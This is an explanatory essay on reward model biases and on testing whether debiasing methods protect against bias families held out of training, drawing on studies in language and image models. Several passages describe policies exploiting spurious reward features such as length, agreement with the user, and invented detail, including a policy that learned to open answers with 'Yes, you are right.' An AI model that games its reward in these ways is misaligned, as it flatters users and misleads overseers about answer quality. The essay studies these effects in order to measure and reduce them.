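# Testing reward model debiasing on held-out bias families

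## What is a reward model bias, and what would it mean to remove one nobody has named?

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a modified last layer, that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or another AI system, picked the better of two answers. They then use its scores to train a second language model, called the policy, or to select among the policy's answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is appealing because it can teach goals that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as being helpful.

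Reward models have been found to favour answers for being long, using bold type, sounding confident or agreeing with the user. A trait that raises the score without making the answer better is called a bias, or spurious feature. Most methods for removing biases start with someone naming the bias, but some are also claimed to protect against biases that nobody has named. That claim is hard to check because the obvious test, measuring the bias before and after applying the method, requires someone to name the bias first.

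### From pairs of answers to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, it gives the probability that a judge picks A:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the loss for one pair as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding five points to every answer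 to one prompt changes no predicted choice, so absolute scores can't be compared across prompts.

Suppose a prompt asks why ice floats. Answer A is "Ice is less dense than water, so it floats." Answer B opens with the same sentence and spends three more on how freezing locks the water molecules into an open lattice. A labeller picks B because of the lattice. The training data record only that B won, and B is also longer. The reward model can lower its loss by crediting explanation, length, or some mixture of the two. Take a toy reward model whose score is w₁ × explanation + w₂ × length. One training step on this pair raises w₂ in proportion to the gap in length, whatever the labeller's reason was. Later pairs can reverse this, since a short, well-explained answer that beats a long, empty one lowers w₂ again. If such pairs are rare, or if labellers take length as a sign of effort, the increase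 in w₂ remains. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind will not fix this, because the larger sample contains the same correlation.

They also show how strongly a policy can pick up such a correlation. In a partly synthetic dataset, they put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained a policy against an ordinary reward model fitted to those pairs and sampled fifty answers to each test prompt. For 93% of the prompts, all fifty answers contained the phrase. Some of that came from the initial policy, which they had trained on the chosen answers, but the reward model also mattered a great deal, because the figure fell to 20% when they used one version of their debiased reward model instead.

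Scores reach a policy by two routes, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, use both. In best-of-N selection the policy writes N answers and the reward model's top scorer is the one that survives. The policy itself does not change; the reward model works as a filter. In reinforcement learning the training process alters the policy so that its answers score higher, minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The policy that best balances score against penalty has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

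π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The new probability of an answer y is its old probability times the exponential of its score divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how heavy the penalty is. A one-point lead multiplies an answer's relative odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.5. So two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies if one spreads its scores more widely.

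### Measuring a bias

The simplest way to measure a bias is to subtract the average score of answers without a trait from the average score of answers with it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why this misleads. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, comparing the two groups measures the effect of typos as well as sentiment, and can show a large sentiment effect in a reward model that ignores sentiment.

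The remedy is a counterfactual pair: two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single trait. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, build on such pairs to define the bias strength of a trait t:

B(t) = mean over prompts x of [ r(x, answer with t) − r(x, answer without t) ]

Correctness should also have a large positive strength under this formula, so positive strength alone does not make a trait a bias. They therefore have a capable language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the two versions as a stand-in for human readers, and count the trait as a bias only if this judge picks the version with the trait less than half the time. The judge's preferences may differ from those of human readers, so they also print sample pairs that a reader can check.

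They tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led a prominent ranking when they wrote. On questions about political opinions, putting three spaces between words instead of one raised the score by about 1.2 points, although the judge picked the oddly spaced version in 2% of pairs. On requests to draft a workplace email, the same spacing lowered the score by 3.7 points. Bulleted lists had a bias strength of 0.02 over a broad mixture of prompts and 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Bias strength therefore depends on both the reward model and the set of prompts, and a reward model can appear unbiased on a broad mixture while being strongly biased on one type of prompt.

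In practice, a language model does the rewriting that produces counterfactual pairs, and it may change more than the trait being tested. Reber and colleagues planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a language model to change only the opening letter. One review scored −7.6 with its typos. The rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, so this comparison alone suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But the rewriter had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote its own output to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6 and the apparent effect disappeared. Their estimator therefore compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, so that side-edits cancel out. It is sound if the rewriter makes the same side-edits in both directions and if those edits add to the score independently of the trait. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy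 instead use rewriters from three companies and require an effect to appear with at least two of them.

Raw strengths have a further defect when the aim is to compare reward models. Nothing forces two models to spread their scores equally: one may run from −20 to 20 and another from −2 to 2 on the same answers. The strength has to be divided by the spread, for which the usual choice is the standard deviation. Reber and colleagues report their effects in this standardised form, known in statistics as Cohen's d. Here is an invented case, with two reward models and four counterfactual pairs that add bold type to an answer:

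| | Score change in the four pairs | Bias strength | Spread of scores | Normalised strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | +1.2, +0.4, +0.8, +1.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Model Q | +0.3, +0.1, +0.5, +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

Model P looks more than three times as biased as Q on the raw figures. But relative to the spread of each model's scores, bold type has half as much effect in P as in Q, and it will overturn fewer rankings. The spread should come from the same answers for every model, preferably several to each prompt, because arbitrary differences in score level between prompts would otherwise inflate it.

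The same division is needed when comparing a reward model before and after debiasing. A "debiasing" step that only halved every score would halve every raw bias strength, but best-of-N selection would still choose the same answers, and the normalised strength would not change. In reinforcement learning at a fixed β, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy drifts less towards good and bad traits alike. Results for reinforcement learning should therefore include β alongside the normalised strength.

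### What a method knows in advance

Debiasing methods differ in what their developers must tell them, and this decides what a test of them can show.

Some debiasing methods target only biases that are named in advance. BiasReducer starts with predefined traits such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, learns a correction to the reward model's final layer for each, and then automatically picks the corrections that matter most for a new dataset. It cannot pick a correction for a trait outside that list. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method that finds the neurons most closely tied to five common spurious features and replaces their activations with median values. The paper leaves other biases, such as list formatting, to future work. Wang, Zhao and colleagues sort answers into bins by a factor that the developer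 supplies, such as length, and penalise the reward model in training when the distribution of its scores differs from bin to bin.

Other methods need labelled examples of one bias at a time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collect concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, average the reward model's internal activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that represents wordiness, and they remove that component from every answer's activations before the model scores it. The developer doesn't need to know whether the model rewards or penalises length, which is useful because models differ. Of the five reward models they tested, an older one rewarded wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised them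 so heavily that they preferred concise wrong answers to wordy correct ones. Debiasing therefore has to bring the effect of length on the score closer to zero, and a method that only lowers the reward for length can make the bias worse in a model that already penalises it.

A last group of methods receives no list of biases. The leading example is CROME, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. It trains on rewrites that improve or degrade an answer along traits said to cause quality, such as factual accuracy, and on pairs marked as ties. It still needs a list of those traits, which a language model draws up. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) take a more mathematical approach in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors, some spurious and some not, generate the text, and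 they argue that the data are enough to recover the non-spurious ones even when no measurement of the spurious ones is available. The guarantee depends on that assumption about how the text arises.

These no-list methods give the clearest meaning to removing a bias that nobody has named. Srivastava and colleagues allow the spurious traits to be numerous and unknown, and model the true reward as depending only on the prompt and the causes of quality. If a reward model's scores also depended only on these, changing any spurious trait without changing the causes of quality would not change the score. Every bias would have a strength of zero, including those nobody had thought to look for.

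No experiment can check this for every trait at once, but one can test the narrower claim that protection extends beyond the traits used to build the method. If it does, the normalised strength of a trait left out of that process should be nearer zero afterwards than before. Srivastava and colleagues make a similar claim when they report that working on the causes of quality is largely enough to reduce sensitivity to a much wider set of spurious traits. For methods that start from a list or from examples, this is an additional claim that developers may or may not make. In either case, the reward model must still rank good answers above bad ones, since giving every answer the same score would also remove every bias.

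### Which answers the measurement covers

A bias strength is an average over answers, so it depends on which answers are included. Usually they come from a fixed set of prompts and answers, often a public benchmark, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the answers a policy gives after being optimised against the reward model. The two distributions can differ a good deal, and so can the biases that show up in them. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty shortened a policy's answers as intended but also made the policy overconfident.

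The triple spaces show why the gap can matter. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found none in the ordinary answers they sampled, and they caution that a policy may never learn a trait so far from its initial behaviour. Suppose one answer in a million has triple spaces, and they add 1.2 points to any answer. Under the formula for the optimised policy, about three answers in a million would have them at β = 1, and about one in seven would at β = 0.1. An audit set of ordinary answers would contain no triple spaces in either case.

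## Why does removing the named biases say so little about new ones?

Bringing a reward model's bias strength for length close to zero shows little about whether the model now judges answers more on their merits or would resist a trait that nobody tested. Debiasing against a named trait removes the reward for that trait and leaves the rest alone. The preference data still contain other traits that predict which answer won, so the model still learns to reward them. Developers also name the traits that are easiest to notice and measure, so the named biases are a poor sample of all the biases a reward model may have.

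### What happens to the traits nobody named

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out the first two steps exactly for a simple classifier. Its input has one genuine feature and several shortcuts, which are features that predict the right label in training but may not do so elsewhere. A bias in a reward model is a shortcut in this sense. Alavi assumes that, among examples with the same label, the features vary independently of one another. Training then gives each feature a say in the decision equal to its log-odds:

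s = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of training examples in which the feature points to the right label. If a debiasing method randomises one shortcut in the training data, that shortcut's influence drops to zero, but the influence of every other shortcut stays the same.

The Bradley-Terry loss applies the same logistic form to the difference between two answers, so the same arithmetic works for preference pairs. Suppose that in the training pairs the better-explained answer wins 75% of the time, the longer answer 80%, and the answer with more bold type 70%. The log-odds are 1.10 for explanation, 1.39 for length and 0.85 for bold type. In a new pair, the better-explained answer is shorter but has more bold type. Its score lead is 1.10 − 1.39 + 0.85 = 0.56, so the reward model ranks it first. After debiasing against bold type, the lead is 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29, and the longer, worse answer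 wins. The weight on length is unchanged, but debiasing has removed the bold-type bias that happened to offset it.

Debiasing can still help. If the better-explained answer had been short and plain, debiasing would have changed its lead from −1.14 to −0.29, which still ranks it below the other answer but by less. Alavi proves that in this setting accuracy on the worst-off group of examples never falls as a method covers more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups can. A method also doesn't need to cover every shortcut, as long as the genuine feature outweighs all the remaining ones combined. In the example, debiasing against length would have been enough, because explanation (1.10) outweighs bold type (0.85). A developer who names the strongest biases might therefore not need to name the others, but confirming this requires an estimate of how strong the others are.

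Real traits are also correlated. Long answers tend to contain more bold type, so when a method suppresses length, the reward model can put more weight on bold type, an unnamed trait, as a proxy for length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy will shift towards such correlated traits during training.

### A controlled test with seven biases

Testing this argument requires data whose biases are all known, which ordinary preference data don't provide. The clearest controlled evidence comes from image classification. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) built a dataset called Biased MNIST. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell, and the task is to recognise the digit. Seven other variables differ between images: the background colour, the digit's colour and position, the shape and colour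 of distracting objects in the other cells, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each variable has ten possible values, one typical of each digit. In training, a variable takes the value typical of the image's digit 70% of the time, so 70% of the 1s are green, for example. In testing it does so 10% of the time, as it would by chance.

They compared an ordinary network with seven debiasing methods, five of which need labels for the biases they target. Group upweighting sorts the training images into groups by digit and named variable, and gives rare groups more weight. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. RUBi trains a second network to guess the digit from the named variable alone, and gives more weight to images where that guess is wrong. In each of seven runs, they named one variable to these methods and hid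 the other six.

For every variable they then compared accuracy on images with the typical value to accuracy on the rest. A large gap means that the network leans on the variable. Their results for the run that named the distractor shape give these gaps, in percentage points:

| Variable | Standard network | Upweighting | Group DRO | RUBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor shape (named) | 30.0 | 4.4 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
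| Background colour | 31.2 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 35.9 |
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 38.2 | 35.0 | 40.4 |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 | 34.8 | 33.9 | 36.7 |
| Texture pattern | 30.3 | 36.1 | 34.1 | 36.8 |
| Texture colour | 25.5 | 33.7 | 29.9 | 33.5 |
| Digit position | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

When shape was the named variable, upweighting and RUBi nearly closed its gap, but the gap widened for every hidden variable except position, which the standard network had barely used. The other six runs look similar, with a named gap of at most 4.4 points for upweighting and 6.5 for RUBi. Shrestha and colleagues describe group DRO in the same terms, but, leaving position aside, its gap on the named variable ranged from 16 to 26 points, which is still large, though smaller than its gaps on the hidden variables.

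A gap can also narrow because the network gets worse on both groups. In the run above, upweighting cut accuracy from 69.2% to 25.6% on images with the typical shape and from 39.2% to 21.2% on the others. To capture this, Shrestha and colleagues report unbiased accuracy, which averages over groups so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Its average over the seven runs was 42.0% for the standard network, 30.1% for upweighting and 27.2% for group DRO.

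RUBi did better in some runs. When the distractor colour was the named variable, its unbiased accuracy was 49.5%, well above the standard network's, and its gap on the named colour was only 4.6 points. Its gaps on the hidden variables other than position were still between 30 and 34 points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy and the named bias would have called the method a success, although the network relied on the hidden variables about as much as a standard one.

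The same methods look far better on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. CelebA has one main bias, gender, since blond men make up under 1% of the training images. With gender labels, upweighting raised unbiased accuracy from 80.3% to 87.4%, and group DRO raised it to 88.5%. If Shrestha and colleagues had tested only on CelebA, both methods would have looked like clear improvements.

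Naming more biases did not reliably help. With all seven variables named at once, group DRO's accuracy fell to 16.6% and RUBi's to 10.0%, the rate for guessing. Upweighting reached 44.0%, slightly above the standard network. Sorting images by seven ten-valued variables creates ten million combinations, far more than a training set can fill, so methods that compare groups run out of examples. Many reward model methods edit one trait at a time and so avoid this particular problem.

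### When fixing one cue makes another worse

In Biased MNIST the hidden gaps mostly stayed large or grew a little. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports much bigger increases. Its UrbanCars pictures each show a car on a city or country background, next to a city or country object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training pictures. An ordinary network scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mix as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were.

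Li and colleagues then gave four debiasing methods labels for one of the two cues. Whichever cue was labeled, all four did worse than an ordinary network on the other one. With background labels, group DRO cut the loss caused by a misleading background from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the loss caused by a misleading object rose from 11.3 to 26.9. When the methods had labels for both cues, both losses shrank.

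This looks as if the network had learned to rely more on the object. Alavi's arithmetic also allows a milder explanation, the same as in the bold type example, that the background used to outweigh a misleading object and no longer does. The results on pictures where both cues mislead fit this explanation, because every method did better there than the ordinary network. Group DRO, for example, lost 56.5 points, while the ordinary network lost 68.5. Under either explanation, training against one cue gave no protection from the other.

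Alavi tested transfer more directly, with networks that tell cats from dogs in pictures carrying eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border or a tint. After training that randomised four of the shortcuts, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Accuracy got significantly worse on eleven of the fifteen groups of these pictures and improved on none. Alavi used AI tools extensively, including to formulate the proofs, design the experiments and write the code, so independent replication would be useful, but the direction of the effect agrees with the two older studies.

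### Methods that start without a list

The best counter-evidence comes from Learning from Failure (LFF), one of the two methods in Shrestha and colleagues' comparison that need no bias labels. LFF trains one network to rely heavily on whatever is easy to learn, then trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first does poorly on. On Biased MNIST it reached an unbiased accuracy of 56.6%, the best of any method and 14.6 points above the standard network. It also narrowed the gap on six of the seven variables, including background colour, where the gap fell from 31.2 to 15.8 points. None of these variables had been named for LFF, so protection against unnamed biases is possible at least sometimes.

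On CelebA, however, LFF scored 77.8%, below the standard network's 80.3%. On UrbanCars, it reduced the loss caused by a misleading background from 15.3 to 11.6 points but increased the loss caused by a misleading object from 11.2 to 18.4.

Li and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to when a network learns each bias. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were around 71%. A method that infers the bias from what a network learns early will therefore find the background and miss the object. LFF needs no list of biases, but it assumes that biases are easier to learn than the real task and that they appear at the same time. A reward model bias that emerges late in training, or is harder to learn than the real signs of quality, would violate these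 assumptions.

LFF's scores also depended on a setting that controls how strongly the first network relies on easy cues. With the value from the original LFF paper, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else, and they could not reproduce the published results. They found a better value by checking unbiased accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing the groups. So even a method that isn't given a list of biases can use information about them through tuning.

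To see how much this matters in general, they varied the mix of validation images used for picking a model. Their formula weights the accuracy of each group g by its share of the data, p_g, raised to a power α:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α × Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

The researchers trained nine versions of each method and picked the best one at each of seven values of α between −1 and 2, where α sets the balance of groups in the validation data. At α = 1 the validation data have the same imbalance as the training data, at α = 0 all groups count equally, and below zero the rare groups count most. On CelebA, the accuracy of upweighting, group DRO and RUBi on blond men varied widely with α. Two other methods that use bias labels were much steadier but no better than the standard network. The headline accuracies come from models picked on balanced data. Someone guarding against unknown biases should expect lower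 accuracy, because they can't balance the validation data without knowing which groups to balance.

### Why the named biases are a poor sample

A bias can stay off the list for years if the usual test cannot expose it. Li and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a photograph collection that researchers had by then trained on for about a decade. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they came from the websites of carton factories. Networks learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across the models they tried was 10.7 points. The original test pictures of cartons contain no watermark, so the usual test could not expose the problem.

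In Alavi's simple model, a search that repeatedly picks the edit with the largest effect on the output finds shortcuts in order of strength, so the unnamed ones are weaker than the named ones. This ordering depends on having all the candidates to compare, whereas developers start from traits that people can see and count, such as length and bold type. Nobody would have put triple spaces near the top of a list for Skywork-V2-8B.

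Strong biases can also mask each other. Alavi found that when eight shortcuts were present, changing one rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts, while a test that measured the change in the network's output found all eight. This is a reason to measure the strength of a reward model's biases by the change in score as well as by how often a ranking flips.

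A list of biases compiled for one model also may not suit the next. Position had little effect in Biased MNIST, and Shrestha and colleagues suspected this was because the type of network they used is bad at registering location. When they added layers that supply coordinates, the gap for position rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points. The more capable network could exploit a bias in the same data that the earlier one had made little use of. A new reward model built on a stronger language model could likewise exploit traits that its predecessor did not use.

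### Evidence from language models

The closest recent tests in language models concern social stereotypes, so they apply to reward models only by analogy. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four debiasing techniques on ten models, targeting one kind of stereotype at a time among race, religion, gender and profession. It reports that the techniques sometimes reduced the targeted stereotype but frequently worsened others or made the models less coherent. The religion results are the least certain because the test set has only 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race.

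Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a more mixed pattern. They trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters against gender bias only, using multiple-choice questions, and then tested nine attributes including age, religion and disability. Overall accuracy improved on most attributes, which is some evidence of transfer. But half of the questions give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is an option such as "Not answerable". On these questions, all three models got significantly worse on physical appearance, and accuracy also fell on sexual orientation and disability.

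The overall improvement may come partly from the questions sharing a format. The training pairs on gender rewarded "Not answerable" over a guess whenever information was missing, and the same habit would help with questions about age or religion. If so, the models learned to handle one type of question better, and the attributes they improved on were not really new.

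## When are two biases different enough to count as separate families?

Suppose a developer wants to show that a debiasing method works on biases outside its training examples. They include a bias toward many paragraphs in the examples, hold out the bias toward length, and find that the length bias shrinks too. Long answers usually have more paragraphs, so most of the paragraph examples were also length examples, and the result is little better than a test on a named bias.

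*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* shows how much length bias and paragraph-count bias can overlap. It tests an older method whose only correction is to subtract 0.001 points from an answer's score for every character. On benchmark pairs where the better answer was shorter, this raised the accuracy of a reward model called FsfairX from 77.9% to 85.1%. On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy rose even more, from 75.6% to 86.6%, although the penalty ignores paragraphs. Both gains were under two percentage points on a second reward model, which had less to correct. A tester who treated length and paragraph count as separate families would have concluded that the penalty protects against an unseen bias.

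A bias family is a group of biases so closely related that removing one should reduce the others. Testing whether a method protects against unnamed biases requires withholding a whole family. If the families are too narrow, relatives of the withheld bias stay in training and the method looks more general than it is. If they are too broad, the method may fail only because it had too few examples to learn from.

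### The precedent from image recognition

Researchers in image recognition faced this problem several years earlier. They measured robustness on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, which contains test photographs corrupted in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog. Developers improved their scores by training on altered pictures, a technique called data augmentation, and left the exact test corruptions out of training to keep the comparison fair. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested whether leaving them out was enough.

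They started with nine simple alterations, five geometric and four to do with colour, and trained a network on every possible subset, which made 512 training schemes. To measure how closely a scheme resembled a test corruption, they passed pictures through an ordinary network and recorded how each alteration t changed the activations h of its last hidden layer:

f(t) = mean over pictures x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

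The distance from a scheme to a corruption is the gap between the corruption's average f and the nearest f among 100,000 alterations sampled from the scheme. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6, so networks tended to do better on a corruption when their training scheme included something similar. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur, and networks trained that way did well on motion blur without having seen it.

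Mintun and colleagues measured the distance from a test corruption to the nearest training alteration rather than the average one, because a network needs very few similar examples to learn to handle a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. If reward models learn the same way, a few training pairs about paragraphs could spoil a held-out test on length.

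They then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, matched for difficulty on an ordinary network. They settled the selection method before looking at how any augmentation method performed. Some of the error rates, in percent:

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
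| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, beat ordinary training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new corruptions. AugMix matched it on ImageNet-C and was 4.2 points better on the new set. DeepAugment with AugMix still beat ordinary training by 9.4 points on the new corruptions, so much of its protection carried over. Models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different architecture, showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new set was not simply harder.

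The distance measure predicted errors on brightness changes poorly, and it placed one new noise corruption far from impulse noise although the two are alike in kind. Still, the study is the clearest evidence that removing exact duplicates from training is not enough. Mintun and colleagues recommended splitting the corruptions themselves into dissimilar validation and test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that data augmentation remains a dominant approach, so the advice still applies.

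### A working list

Eight families cover most of the reward model biases that researchers have reported so far. Each needs a definition that someone can measure, usually a counterfactual pair:

| Family | What the tester compares |
|---|---|
| Length | A correct answer, and the same answer expanded without new information |
| Layout | The same words as plain text, and with headings, bullets, bold type or extra paragraph breaks |
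| Agreement with the user | The lead of a right answer over a wrong one, when the user gives no opinion and when the user backs the wrong one |
| Expressed confidence | A wrong answer stated flatly, and the same wrong answer with a hedge |
| Answer position | The lead of the right option over a wrong one, with the right option listed first and listed last |
| Style of a particular model | The same content as written by two different models, with length and layout matched |
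| Invented detail | An answer, and the same answer with a made-up quotation, source or figure |
| Odd typography | The same words with normal characters, and with triple spaces, stray quotation marks or look-alike letters |

Agreement and position use leads because the tester changes the prompt, so raw scores can't be compared. The hedge can be a fixed phrase, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", which Fein and colleagues put in front of an answer. In their mathematics pairs for length, the concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. Invented detail deserves its own row because its effect can be large. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of Skywork-V2-8B by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, in which made-up supporting details had a bias strength of 2.52.

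### Grouping by description

This list groups biases by how a person would describe them, which is easy and needs no access to the reward model. But a description may reflect how a bias was produced, or what people call it, and miss what the reward model reacts to.

The largest ready-made collection of alterations shows the problem. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, took pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which the better answer is known, and rewrote them with 28 transformations that should leave the ranking alone. They sort the transformations into three types:

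- Controlled transformations use fixed templates. Examples are putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, adding spaces around punctuation, appending a random web address, and writing the prompt in a simple cipher.
- Naturalistic transformations imitate noise that occurs in practice. They include paraphrases, translation into Spanish and back, typing errors, and letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets.
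- Domain-targeted transformations apply to code, mathematics or safety prompts. One adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one.

Wu and colleagues then measured how far ranking accuracy fell. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. The mathematics pairs also revealed a flaw in RewardBench: every better answer had its result in a box, and every worse answer had it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

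Srivastava and colleagues, who evaluate CROME on reWordBench, describe its three types of transformation as families aimed at different failure modes, but the types make poor families for a test that withholds one from training. Putting spaces around punctuation is a controlled transformation and using look-alike letters is a naturalistic one, but both produce odd typography, so a tester who withheld the controlled type would leave a very similar transformation in training. The cipher is the same type as the quotation marks, even though it mainly tests whether the reward model can read the prompt.

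Most of the 28 transformations change both answers in the same way. A fall in accuracy then shows that the reward model is unstable, but not that it rewards the trait. A reward model could add two points for quotation marks and still rank every pair correctly if both answers had them. The swapped mathematics formats and the code comments change the two answers differently, so they come closer to measuring a bias. A tester could still regroup the transformations by what they change in the text and use them to test typography and layout.

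### Grouping by correlation

A tester can measure every trait on a large set of answers and put traits that rise and fall together in the same family. Many traits can be measured just by counting things like characters, paragraph breaks or bold markers.

Researchers have to choose how strongly two traits must correlate before merging them. Lamparth and colleagues' theory of how debiasing redirects a policy requires traits to be distinct, but its condition rules out only exact redundancy. For two traits scaled to mean zero and variance one, with correlation ρ, the condition reduces to 1 − ρ² > 0, which holds even when ρ is 0.99.

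Lamparth and colleagues also measured one correlation that matters for the list, between length and agreement with the user. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong, and kept those whose writers had been judged at fault. They then analysed 14,375 answers to these posts from eight language models. A language model judge had labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour. After controlling for the model and the post, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter, or about twenty words (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0 characters).

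Each model had also given a one-line verdict on whether the poster was at fault. Verdicts in the poster's favour went with answers only 15 characters shorter, and the interval (30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer) includes zero. The two labels matched on 72.1% of answers, compared with about 51% expected by chance. So "agreement with the user" covers at least two traits that only partly coincide, and whether the family appears linked to length depends on which one is used. However, the verdict came from a separate query, so it does not describe the text whose length was measured.

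The result is observational and concerns one kind of prompt. In two of the eight models, answers that endorsed the user were on average no shorter than the others. A correlation across answers also doesn't establish whether the reward model rewards both traits. It does show that a penalty on long answers could push a policy towards endorsing the user more often, which would make the withheld bias worse.

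### Grouping by transfer

The definition of a family is about what happens to one bias when a method removes another, and a tester can measure that directly. They debias the reward model against trait A, measure trait B before and after, and compute

T(A → B) = 1 − |strength of B after| / |strength of B before|

using normalised strengths. A value of 1 means that B has disappeared, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that B has grown. Repeating this for every pair fills a matrix. The numbers here are invented. Say the initial strengths are 0.60 for length, 0.40 for paragraphs and 0.50 for agreement. Debiasing against length leaves 0.06, 0.12 and 0.55, which gives the top row:

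| Debiased against | Length | Paragraphs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Paragraphs | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Agreement | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

A tester might decide beforehand to merge two traits if debiasing against either one reduces the other at least half as much as it reduces its own target. Debiasing against length removes 90% of the length bias and 70% of the paragraph bias, so the two merge. Debiasing against paragraphs removes 90% of the paragraph bias but only 40% of the length bias, which is just under half as much, so the tester has to check both directions. Agreement remains a separate family under this rule.

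Merging the paragraph and length biases into one family changes the conclusion. If they are separate, a tester who withholds the paragraph bias and trains on length and agreement might report that about 70% of an unseen bias disappeared. If they are one family, both are withheld and the method is trained only on agreement, which reduces the length bias by 5% and makes the paragraph bias slightly worse.

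The matrix depends on the debiasing method used to produce it. A method that protected against every bias would fill the matrix with high values and merge all the biases into one family, leaving no separate family to hold out. The matrix should therefore come from a deliberately narrow method, such as a penalty on one trait, rather than the method under test. It should preferably also come from a different reward model, because a developer who has seen how the held-out biases respond has learned something about them.

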